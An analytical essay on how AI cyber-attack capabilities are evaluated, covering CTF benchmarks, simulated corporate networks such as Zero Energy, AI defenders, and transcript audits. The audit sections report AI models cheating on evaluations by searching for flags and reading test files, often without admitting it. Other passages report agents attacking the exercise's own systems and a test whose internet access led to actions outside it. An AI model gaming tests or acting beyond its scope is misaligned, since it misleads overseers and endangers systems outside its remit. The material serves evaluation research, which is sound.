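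Isolated tasks are still useful because they are safer to share and easier to reset than a network. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) uses 30 web puzzles as stand-ins for real attacks for these reasons. New puzzles are also relatively easy to write, which helps when models may have memorised the old ones. None of the 30 puzzles in that study had public solutions.

Low cost makes it practical to repeat runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran each of four small or older models 100 times against one machine with three weak services. GPT-4o-mini broke into all three in 56 runs, so a single run would have had a 44% chance of missing that it could. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61, but the other 39 were cut short because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. With only one attempt, such a fault could easily be mistaken for a lack of skill. RangeBench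 makes one attempt per range, which is enough for an average over hundreds of ranges but can't show whether a model reliably completes any particular one.

Researchers can also alter an isolated task in controlled ways. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) turned each of 16 Python puzzles into 24 versions solvable by the same method. They ran 13 model configurations five times on every version, for almost 25,000 runs in total. The models solved 98% of the originals and 97% of the versions with renamed variables and functions, so they were not relying on familiar names. Success fell to 64% when the team combined several kinds of useless code, and to between 23% and 29% when a separate program scrambled the code. Almost all the failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit.

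Like the copies in RangeBench, these 384 puzzles measure something that 16 could not. According to Honarvar and colleagues, the families test whether a model's existing skill survives changes to the code and "do not aim to test new cybersecurity competencies". Three of the original puzzles were so easy that nearly every model solved every version, so more copies of those would add almost nothing.

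Isolated tasks can show which skill a model lacks, and this is the strongest reason to keep them. *CyberPersistBench* starts every task after the break-in and requires the model to keep its access when the system restarts or its original password stops working. It scores six levels, each requiring all the previous ones. In the standard set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote a valid configuration file or script in 74.9% of the 203 tasks, but got the operating system to accept it in only 56.2%. It met all the requirements in 42.4%. The biggest loss thus came between writing the file and making it work. A developer could not have learned this from a long attack marked only as "failed".

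*PentestEval* (2025) similarly divides a whole penetration test into six stages and scores each separately. Models averaged only about 0.25 on deciding how to attack and on writing exploits. The full systems it tested completed 3% to 31% of attacks without human help. The stage scores could explain these low completion rates, but a system can also fail by passing poor information from one stage to the next.

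In a long chain, an early failure also hides every later skill. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a Windows network in a scenario that an expert had divided into ten subtasks. No model got past the seventh, even though the team analysed only the best run for each set-up. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have completed the last three.

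Testers can let a model start partway through an attack, so that it can attempt later steps without completing the earlier ones. Isozaki and colleagues gave their models the answer to a failed step, and CyberPersistBench supplies the foothold. If Jiang and colleagues supplied working access to the second machine in each RangeBench chain, they could test the third vulnerability without requiring the model to exploit the first two. A model that then succeeded much more often would probably have been losing track of the attack, while one that still failed would probably lack the skill to exploit the third vulnerability.

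## Simulated company networks

The vulnerable machines in RangeBench are connected in a single line, run Linux and have no defenders. A company network usually has shared Windows accounts, several possible routes between machines, software that blocks known attacks, and staff who respond when that software raises an alarm. Test designers have begun to add these features, but even the most realistic test networks still lack some of them, which limits the claims that a model's score can support.

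### An open set of networks

Liu and colleagues released AgentCyberRange in June 2026. In one part, a model attacks 15 real web applications that contain a total of 110 vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerabilities, 56 were already public and 18 were not. The team created the other 36 and placed them behind ordinary pages, so that a model has to explore the application to find them.

The other part has 8 networks of 15 to 23 machines each, 156 in total. Only 43 lie on an intended attack path. The other 113 are decoys with nothing to exploit, and the models wasted much of their effort on them. The model starts with only the address of an entry point and has to break in first, so this part covers more of an attack than Liu and colleagues' name for it, "post-exploitation", suggests.

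The team tested six models in June 2026, each using either its own agent program (the software that lets a model run commands) or a borrowed one. The table shows the average share of targets that each model solved over three attempts when given only an address.

| Model | Web vulnerabilities | Network targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
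| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of machines or similar targets, not of completed attacks. GPT-5.5's results are consistent with a total of 41 scored targets. It took 13 of these on average and 18 in at least one of the three attempts. In the run that Liu and colleagues describe in most detail, the model moved through several sections of a network and earned credit for the machines it took, but never completed the attack.

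The two columns rank the models in the same order, apart from a tie, as the first and last machines in RangeBench did. But the gaps differ greatly in size. GPT-5.5 was barely ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on web applications but took about twice as large a share of the network targets. Opus's figure excludes 12 runs in which it refused to continue.

AgentCyberRange gives models one of three levels of information. The middle level adds a list of the vulnerable web addresses or a map of the network. The highest adds the type of each web flaw or, for the networks, details such as the identifiers of known vulnerabilities. With the most information, GPT-5.5's averages rose to 33.0% on web applications and 46.3% on networks.

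On web applications, most of the improvement came from the list of vulnerable addresses, which suggests that models often failed because they never found the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page but only 11% of those six away. On the networks, a map alone barely helped several models. Even with the most complete hints, GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the targets, so a lack of information explains only some of its failures.

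Some of the networks have defences, including antivirus software, honeypots (decoy services that alert the defenders when someone accesses them) and a defending AI model that reacts to suspicious activity. The attacking models could sometimes recover after the antivirus software deleted one of their files, but they also set off the honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. The score does not directly penalise this, because it counts only the machines that the attacking model controls. The main results don't compare the same network with its defences on and off.

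Every network involves lateral movement, but only one tests persistence. Liu and colleagues list 12 categories of technique, none of which corresponds to ATT&CK's Exfiltration or Impact, so the test covers taking control of machines better than it covers what an attacker does with them. They also left out phishing, social engineering, Windows domains (groups of machines and accounts under central control), abuse of cloud permissions and attacks through suppliers. Without Windows domains or cloud accounts, even a network of 20 machines with many decoys is quite unlike a typical company's.

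### A network with a planted route

The UK AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones covers an attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the range's 32 steps would take a human 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level CTF tasks, so a reader who had seen only that score would probably have expected it to complete the range more often.

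The average number of steps is harder to interpret. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since three of its ten runs completed all 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from those three runs.

The institute gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving at that limit, so it might have finished more often with more tokens. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With ten attempts each, a rise from three to six could easily be due to chance.

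The newer version was also the first model to complete the institute's industrial range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on the range's ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial equipment, so its score of zero was not evidence that it lacked the skills to attack that equipment.

The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often have, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute was right to conclude only that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and it warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

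### Zero Energy

The institute responded with a series of harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route for an attacker.

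The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has three separate Windows account systems, for the company's corporate, management and research parts. Its defenses include endpoint protection (software on each machine that detects and blocks attacks), signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate workstation for the most powerful administrators (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

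The institute tested three OpenAI models. It gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated fault in the institute's equipment. News reports focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared this with the five months it took to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to make one. Comparing the model with human attackers would require people to attempt the same network.

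Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably do this task. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. But all twelve runs were on one network, so they give little information about how often the model would succeed on another. RangeBench covers many ranges but includes only one attempt at each, so its results give little information about how reliably a model can complete any particular range.

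A planted weakness reflects what its designer already knows how to exploit, so a model that finds one may be recognising a standard exercise. In Zero Energy, which has no planted route, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges. I find this more informative than the success rate because it shows how a model behaves when there is no known answer.

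Leaving out a planted route also makes failure harder to interpret. The route in The Last Ones is divided into 32 steps, so evaluators can report how far a model gets. A network with no intended route has no such list, and until someone breaches it, repeated failures could mean either that the model is weak or that the network is secure. GPT-6 Astra's success showed that the network GPT-5.6 Sol failed to breach was vulnerable. The institute notes, though, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

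The institute says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The two ranges differ in protections, goals and layout as well as in whether they have a planted route, so these results can't show how much difference the planted route makes. Measuring that would require two versions of one network, with a deliberate weakness added to only one.

### What Zero Energy leaves out

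The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to limit the models' help with hacking. This is reasonable in a test of capability, since a refusal would hide what a model can do. However, the results don't apply to someone using the public version, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened those safeguards before launch.

The network also had no security team to monitor it or respond, although its endpoint protection worked automatically. The institute turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which isolates some stored login data, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. Success depended on recovering a stored credential, so this may have made the task easier. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Many real companies take longer than that to install updates, so I don't think this is a serious departure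 from reality.

The network is small, with no cloud services, no real employees and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. Zorz quotes the institute's view that a network kept entirely on a company's premises "is unusual today". These omissions make the task easier in some ways and harder in others. A larger and messier network would have more places to search, but it would also have more weaknesses to find and employees who could be tricked into letting an attacker in.

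The goal was also narrow. A run succeeded when the model recovered the research administrator's credential, so Zero Energy did not test whether a model could find the valuable research, copy it out undetected or damage the systems. Someone with full administrative control could probably do much of this, at least on an unmonitored network, but the successful runs don't demonstrate it.

### Where the attack began

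Models in Zero Energy were supposed to start outside the protected network and get past its externally accessible machines, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal services from the start. They had no passwords for the company's accounts, but the institute says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

The error changes what the test covers. Zero Energy was designed to require ATT&CK's Initial Access tactic, so an auditor working from the design would tag it with that tactic, but one working from the actual runs could not. A count of tactics would show only a small loss, one in fifteen, but on the kill chain the test covers an attack that starts partway through rather than a complete one.

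Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking well-protected systems. The institute says its results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models that rating. The runs do support the parts of the criterion about novel strategies and a broad goal, and mostly support the part about well-protected systems. They are much weaker evidence for "end-to-end", because they did not include the first part of the attack.

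A model can also meet the definition of the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems. The rating could therefore be right even if Zero Energy provided no evidence about breaking in from outside. The models might also have broken in without the error, but twelve successes from the wrong starting point can't establish whether they would have.

The institute described and hardened one network, but because of a configuration error, the models attacked a different and easier one. The result can support the claim that the models could take over a network with this kind of error, but not that they could get through the outer defences as designed. Real networks have configuration errors too, so I think it is partly right to say that a model which benefits from one is behaving like a real intruder.

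A test can reasonably start inside the network, since intruders often get their first access from a stolen password or a careless employee. Tests on the practice network GoAD deliberately begin after that point. But the starting position must be known, and the conclusions must match it. The next version of Zero Energy will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

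### Adding defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides the most direct evidence of how active defence affects a model's results. Claude Opus 4.6 first attacked undefended networks, then repeated the attacks with AI defenders present. The tests on two networks from MHBench covered several arrangements, each with a one-hour limit. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured when Opus 4.6 was also the defender.

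| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The range of results for one defender on the larger network comes from three trials with the defender on different machines. The paper says these defenders prevented the capture of 30% to 40% of the flags. But the attacker missed 33% with no defender, so a single defender made almost no difference. The paper's introduction also gives the undefended result on this network as 100%, although its detailed results give 20 of 30 flags.

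Full defence stopped the attacks completely, but on the larger network it did so by blocking connections until every server was unreachable. The scores count flags but don't measure whether the services still worked, so they reward a defence that few real companies could use for long, because it would also shut out their customers. A more realistic test would also check that ordinary users could still reach the websites and files they needed.

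The researchers then used two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs training for military and government clients. Here they measured how many machines the attacker fully controlled. The defender had administrator passwords, a full description of the network, and 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. They also tried alias2-mini, a smaller model, as the defender.

| Exercise | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
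|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 in about 12 hours | 11 of 13 in under 5 hours |
| A healthcare provider and a government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | None in about 7 hours | None in under 5 hours |

In the technology company, the better defender made the attack take about three times as long and nearly halved the number of machines lost. The attacker still took over the company's central account system because the defender had left the monitoring tools poorly protected. When alias2-mini defended, the result was much the same as with no defender. Adding a defender is therefore not enough to make a test realistic.

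The defence's apparently complete victory in the second exercise came in a run of only seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours to take all 16 machines, and it took only three in its first session of about four hours. The fairest comparison for the defended run is therefore with a few machines, not 16. The researchers ended the defended run because the attacker had stopped making progress, so more time might not have helped it.

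The result for the defender alias2-mini is an even stronger reason for doubt. Many of its actions missed the part of the network under attack, and some of its rules protected only its own machine. The attacker still made no progress, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and other protections. Opus 4.6 did detect and block the attacker, but this network might have withstood the attack for several hours without it. It would take repeated runs of the same length, with and without a defender, to separate the defender's effect from that of the existing protections.

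The attacks in these experiments were noisy. In the second exercise, Opus 4.6 identified the attacker after monitoring tools had produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. Nobody would have responded to those alerts in The Last Ones or Zero Energy. A model that succeeds on an undefended network by trying everything may succeed only because no one responds to the alerts it triggers.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also argues that AI defenders would keep tests difficult, because better models would strengthen both attack and defence. This is appealing because Zero Energy took five months to build and was defeated the first time the institute used it. An AI defender is also cheap to run. The one that controlled all 30 machines in the larger MHBench network cost $1.31. However, a test that gets harder with each new model is a poor way to track progress. Evaluators could solve this by keeping one defender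 unchanged to compare attackers, and adding a newer one to see whether defence is keeping up.

Evidence from Irregular suggests that undefended networks could give a misleading picture of how quickly the risk is growing. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at long attacks, but averaged 52% on separate evasion tasks, against 51% for Sol. If those tasks are a fair sample, undefended networks test the skills that have improved most but don't test evasion, which has hardly improved. A well-monitored network might show a smaller gap between the two models.

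### Time limits and internet access

Time limits affect these results at least as much as some network features do. AgentCyberRange stops each attempt after two hours, and the MHBench sessions lasted one hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, and GPT-6 Astra's median success took almost two days. Under either limit, both models would have scored zero on this network, and the institute might have concluded that it was secure.

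Real intruders can often spend days or weeks on an attack, so a limit of one or two hours is unrealistic for anything but a quick intrusion. Evaluators have practical reasons for such limits. Ghanem explains that the institute often has only a short time to study a model before its release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and long runs on many networks would not fit into four days without a lot of parallel computing. A success within the limit is still evidence of capability, but a low score from a short test is only weak evidence of safety.

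The institute kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs, so the models had to work with what they already had or could build. A real attacker can look up documentation, read about recent vulnerabilities and download tools. The restriction probably made the task harder than it would be for an attacker using the same model with internet access, which is one reason to think the results understate what the models can do.

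Internet access also makes a test less secure and its scores less reliable. In August 2026, the institute left internet access on during a test to make it more realistic, which led to actions outside the test. More routinely, agents can find published solutions online. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a team of agents submitted 19 of 27 flags on a commercial practice network, but the researchers accepted only 14 because the agents had looked up public walkthroughs. Searching online is realistic behavior for an attacker, but a real company's network has no published walkthrough.

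Cutting off the internet doesn't remove every risk. The same researchers found that when a defender blocked the attacking agents, some also attacked the systems running the exercise, including the defender's machine, so the researchers had to add explicit limits on what the agents could target. These limits make a test safer and its results easier to interpret, but they also take away some of the freedom an attacker would have. A possible compromise is a closed network with a fixed copy of useful public documents and tools, which would give models much of the benefit of the internet without connecting them to it.

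### Scenarios that outsiders can't inspect

Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. The model has to keep the whole attack going, change its plan when necessary and recover when a step fails. The benchmark has a similar purpose to the institute's ranges, but it uses ten long scenarios instead of one or two networks.

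GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It never solved the tenth, so its average on the other nine was about 66%. In the institute's test on Zero Energy, a single difficult network, Astra succeeded almost every time, while in Irregular's test it succeeded about two times in three across nine different scenarios. Astra outperformed Sol in both tests, which makes it less likely that its advantage comes from a peculiarity of one of them.

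Outsiders can learn very little about what those scenarios cover. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* says that the company's evaluation suite is private and that it will give full details of one example challenge. Privacy limits misuse and keeps the answers out of training data, which is why 3CB's designers withheld their hardest challenges.

Outside researchers can't repeat the kind of checking that found conflicting labels in 3CB and misleading ones for NYU CTF Bench. They can't count how many scenarios involve Lateral Movement or Exfiltration, or see whether the one that GPT-6 Astra never solved was the only one with an active defender. They also can't tell whether the ten scenarios represent ten kinds of attack or several versions of the same one, so they don't know how wide a range of attacks the 59% average covers.

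Irregular has published some of its methods, including a system for scoring the difficulty of scenarios like these (*Introducing SOLVE+*). A difficulty score helps readers interpret a success rate, but it does not measure coverage, since ten very hard scenarios could all test the same few tactics.

The company could release more without giving the scenarios away. For each one, it could state the number of machines, the operating systems, the starting position, the defences, the time limit and the ATT&CK tactics that successful runs used. An independent auditor with access to the scenarios could check a sample of those descriptions. Zero Energy shows why such details matter. The institute's technical report described the starting position and admitted the configuration error. If the institute had published only the twelve successes in twelve runs, readers would reasonably have assumed that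 the models had broken in from outside.

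## Checks of how tasks were solved

A task's label shows only what its designer meant to test, so several groups have checked large numbers of transcripts to see how models solved their tasks. A transcript contains the model's commands, their output and any reasoning the model wrote down. All of the groups found that models passed some tasks without using the intended skill, but their estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on what they count.

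*Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes an audit at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. It defines cheating as succeeding by exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. For example, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a model is supposed to use a particular known vulnerability to produce a certain effect on a server. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the model produced the effect without using that vulnerability.

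In one case, the task was to send a request built to trap the server in an endless loop. The model instead sent a flood of data until the server stopped responding. ATT&CK puts both methods under the tactic Impact and the technique Endpoint Denial of Service, so the task's label would be correct either way. But flooding a server takes almost none of the skill in exploiting software that the intended method requires.

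### An audit of 1,518 transcripts

The highest rates come from Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*. The team works at Dreadnode, a security company, and ran 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 CTF puzzles from past competitions. The models had a command line and tools for searching and reading the web. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts:

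- The baseline prompt did not mention cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to exploit the actual vulnerability, and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files.
- The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

A language model judged all 1,518 transcripts, and a program scanned them for suspicious patterns. The judge then reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled any that remained. The team left out 23 transcripts from one model that had mostly stopped without doing anything.

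| Prompt | Attempts | Passes | Passes without cheating | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheating | Share of passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 506 | 210 | 132 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | 483 | 204 | 174 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 | 174 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated scores up to fivefold, because GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks under the baseline prompt but only two of them without cheating. Counting only those two makes the model look weaker than it was, because a model that looks up an answer might still have been able to solve the task itself. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8's count rose from 8 to 20, far more than the difference of about four tasks that the team would expect by chance. The 26.1% is therefore better treated as a minimum,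 and results under the other two prompts suggest that these models could solve about 35% of the tasks themselves.

On some tasks, though, the models seem to have lacked the skill. Five of the 23 tasks were never solved honestly under the baseline prompt, and they account for 40 of the 78 cheated passes. Under the two stricter prompts, models honestly solved two of the five several times and a third once, but never solved the other two.

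Nearly all the baseline cheating involved web searches (161 of 167 cases, including failed attempts). Under the severe prompt, web search cases fell to 25, while cases of looking for the answer in the test's own files and systems rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Instructions are easy to add and clearly help, but evaluators who want results free of cheating also have to block these shortcuts.

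### Why NIST found so much less

Hamin and Edelman's figure for Cybench is 0.3% of all logs, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's baseline figure is 15.4% (78 of 506), still about 50 times as high as Hamin and Edelman's.

The tools probably explain much of the difference. CAISI's agents had to write their own commands or code to reach the internet, whereas Dreadnode's had a search tool. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports that adding web search to an agent raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. The agent was instructed to begin every task with a search, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would have searched otherwise.

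The two audits also covered different models. CAISI analysed old logs and found only four Cybench tasks solved through online answers, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Both were among the newest models it had tested. Most of the models in Dreadnode's audit are more recent. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model in both audits, did not solve any tasks by cheating in either.

The definitions of cheating also differ: CAISI counted only solutions that resulted from cheating, while Dreadnode's judge counted any search for the solution, even one that returned nothing. Some of the 78 cheated passes may therefore have been achieved without help from the search. CAISI also calls its figure a lower bound, because its reviewing software may have missed cases. The choice of tasks probably matters less, since Dreadnode's 23 tasks are a subset of CAISI's 40.

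Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that rules against cheating in other evaluators' prompts may have kept earlier estimates low. Such rules can't explain CAISI's result on Cybench, because CAISI's prompts at the time did not forbid models to look up flags or walkthroughs, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

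The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found intermediate rates of attempted cheating on its own cyber tasks, which have explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that all the models it checked sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures include failed attempts, as do the comparable Dreadnode figures of 33.0% under the baseline prompt, 18.6% under the standard one and 8.5% under the severe one. The two teams' results are fairly similar when rules are in place. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those it has published.

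### Where the flags came from

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined where each flag came from, regardless of whether the model had broken a rule. They ran six models on 240 challenges from Cybench, Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF and CTFTiny, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every step in the transcripts. The team then checked whether the model had attacked the target before the flag first appeared. People reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning.

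The models recovered 1,056 flags. The counts below follow from the published totals, using the Claude judge's labels.

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after an attack on it | 770 | 72.9% |
| The model's reasoning, which people confirmed as a valid derivation | 115 | 10.9% |
| The environment, with no attack beforehand | 151 | 14.3% |
| The model's memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
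| A leak, a guess or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues emphasise the first row, which ranges from 62% to 87% of flags across the four benchmarks. Its standard is strict for puzzles, since someone who breaks a cipher by working through the mathematics has solved it, even without running an attack. The last three rows are more worrying. Together they make up 16.2% of the flags, with shares of 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench.

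Cybench's 31.0% and Dreadnode's 37.1% measure different things, although the figures are close. Most of Dreadnode's cases were web searches. In the study by Milner and colleagues, flags exposed in the environment outnumbered flags that models remembered or looked up, 151 to 17. An exposed flag is mainly a fault in the task, and turning off the internet would not fix it.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper gives these drops as percentages, but they match its other figures only as percentage points. The models' ranking also changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings (1 means no change, 0 means no relationship) was 0.88 on Cybench but −0.06 on Hack The Box. These correlations are imprecise because, with only six models, small changes in score can reorder the ranking.

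The same task can also test different things in different models. On 40.3% of the 196 challenges where models recovered at least one flag, some models had attacked the target first and others had not. This share falls only to 33.2% when valid derivations also count as solutions. An auditor therefore can't check a task with one model and assume that its label will hold for another.

One Cybench cryptography task looks flawed in both audits. All six models that Milner and colleagues tested found its flag without attacking anything, and none of the 22 models that Dreadnode tested solved it legitimately under any prompt.

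### A coverage table before and after an audit

Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, labeled with five of ATT&CK's fifteen tactics. A model captures 13 flags. An auditor reads the transcripts and finds that for five of them, the model looked up the answer or came across the flag without attacking anything. These numbers are invented.

| Tactic on the label | Tasks | Flags found | Flags found using the labelled technique |
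|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Credential Access | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Privilege Escalation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lateral Movement | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 8 |

The model's score falls from 65% to 40%, and the number of tactics in which it has shown any skill falls from five to three. The benchmark still covers five tactics, because the tasks have not changed. Each tactic loses one pass, which was the only pass for the two tactics with the fewest tasks. In 3CB, where most tactics have a single challenge, one shortcut could also remove all evidence of skill in a tactic.

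The model scored zero on Lateral Movement because it failed one of the two tasks and bypassed the other. One failure doesn't show that the model can't move between machines, and the bypassed task gives no information either way. The model's true overall score could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, depending on how many of the five bypassed tasks it could have solved without the shortcuts. To narrow this range, the evaluators would have to close the shortcuts and rerun those five tasks.

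A model can also solve a task legitimately without using the method its label describes. If the designer expected the model to gain administrator rights by exploiting a flaw, but it found a password instead, the pass is valid but should be counted under Credential Access. Similarly, the configuration error in Zero Energy let models skip Initial Access without breaking any rule.

### Partial credit

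In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten practice machines and scored the steps toward the flag as well as the flag itself. They used public walkthroughs to divide each attack into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first command line on the target. A model earned a checkpoint by achieving the result, whichever tool it used.

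In preliminary tests, no model captured the final flag on any machine, so scoring only the flag would have given every model zero. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest model completed 5%. These models are now old, but the results show what intermediate scores add. The models made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps and then tended to get lost. Some got into the machine as an ordinary user and looked for the flag without first trying to gain administrator rights.

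Every checkpoint counts equally and the machines have only one known route, so a score of 35% mostly reflects the early steps and may show nothing about a model's ability on the later ones. A model that found a second route would also miss checkpoints it didn't need. Checkpoints could still help catch shortcuts, because a model that gets the flag without passing most of them has either found another route or skipped the attack.

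Al-Kaswan and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the scoring. Their software used one model to summarise each transcript and then a model to judge the summary. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the best pair of models had an agreement of 0.72 with human raters, compared with 0.78 between the humans. Every pair that used Grok 4.1 Fast for the summaries scored below zero, apparently because the summaries removed or distorted evidence before the judge saw it.

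### Judges' errors and disputed definitions

Other audits depend on automated judges too, because transcripts are long and numerous. Dreadnode's judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages, so the team added further checks. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn that judges may favour output from models like themselves and sometimes report content that isn't there. They recommend that people check a sample of the transcripts the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

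CAISI's reviewing models made far fewer false accusations once they had the intended solution to compare against. Milner and colleagues did not have intended solutions, so their judges had to infer what counted as an attack. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases and agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the solves classed as genuine and 86.7% of the flags classed as coming from the target without an attack. This agreement is high enough for estimating overall rates, but the judges could easily be wrong about any single transcript.

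Identifying the technique used is harder than detecting a shortcut. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) tested whether language models could identify ATT&CK techniques from a computer's record of its own activity. The best model that could run locally included the right technique in its first five guesses 66.57% of the time, and a leading cloud model did about 24 percentage points better. Even when the right technique is among the five guesses, someone still has to pick it out.

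Asking a model how it solved a task is an unreliable check. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not help either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions AISI classed as cheating, The Decoder reports.

Even a perfect judge would need a definition of cheating. Lee and colleagues count relying on a published solution as cheating but point out that competitors normally search the web for similar cases and techniques. Dreadnode allows searches for techniques but not for the puzzle itself. Its baseline prompt prohibited neither kind of search, so if cheating means breaking an explicit rule, most of its baseline cases don't qualify. Those cases still provide little evidence of whether the model could have solved the puzzle on its own.

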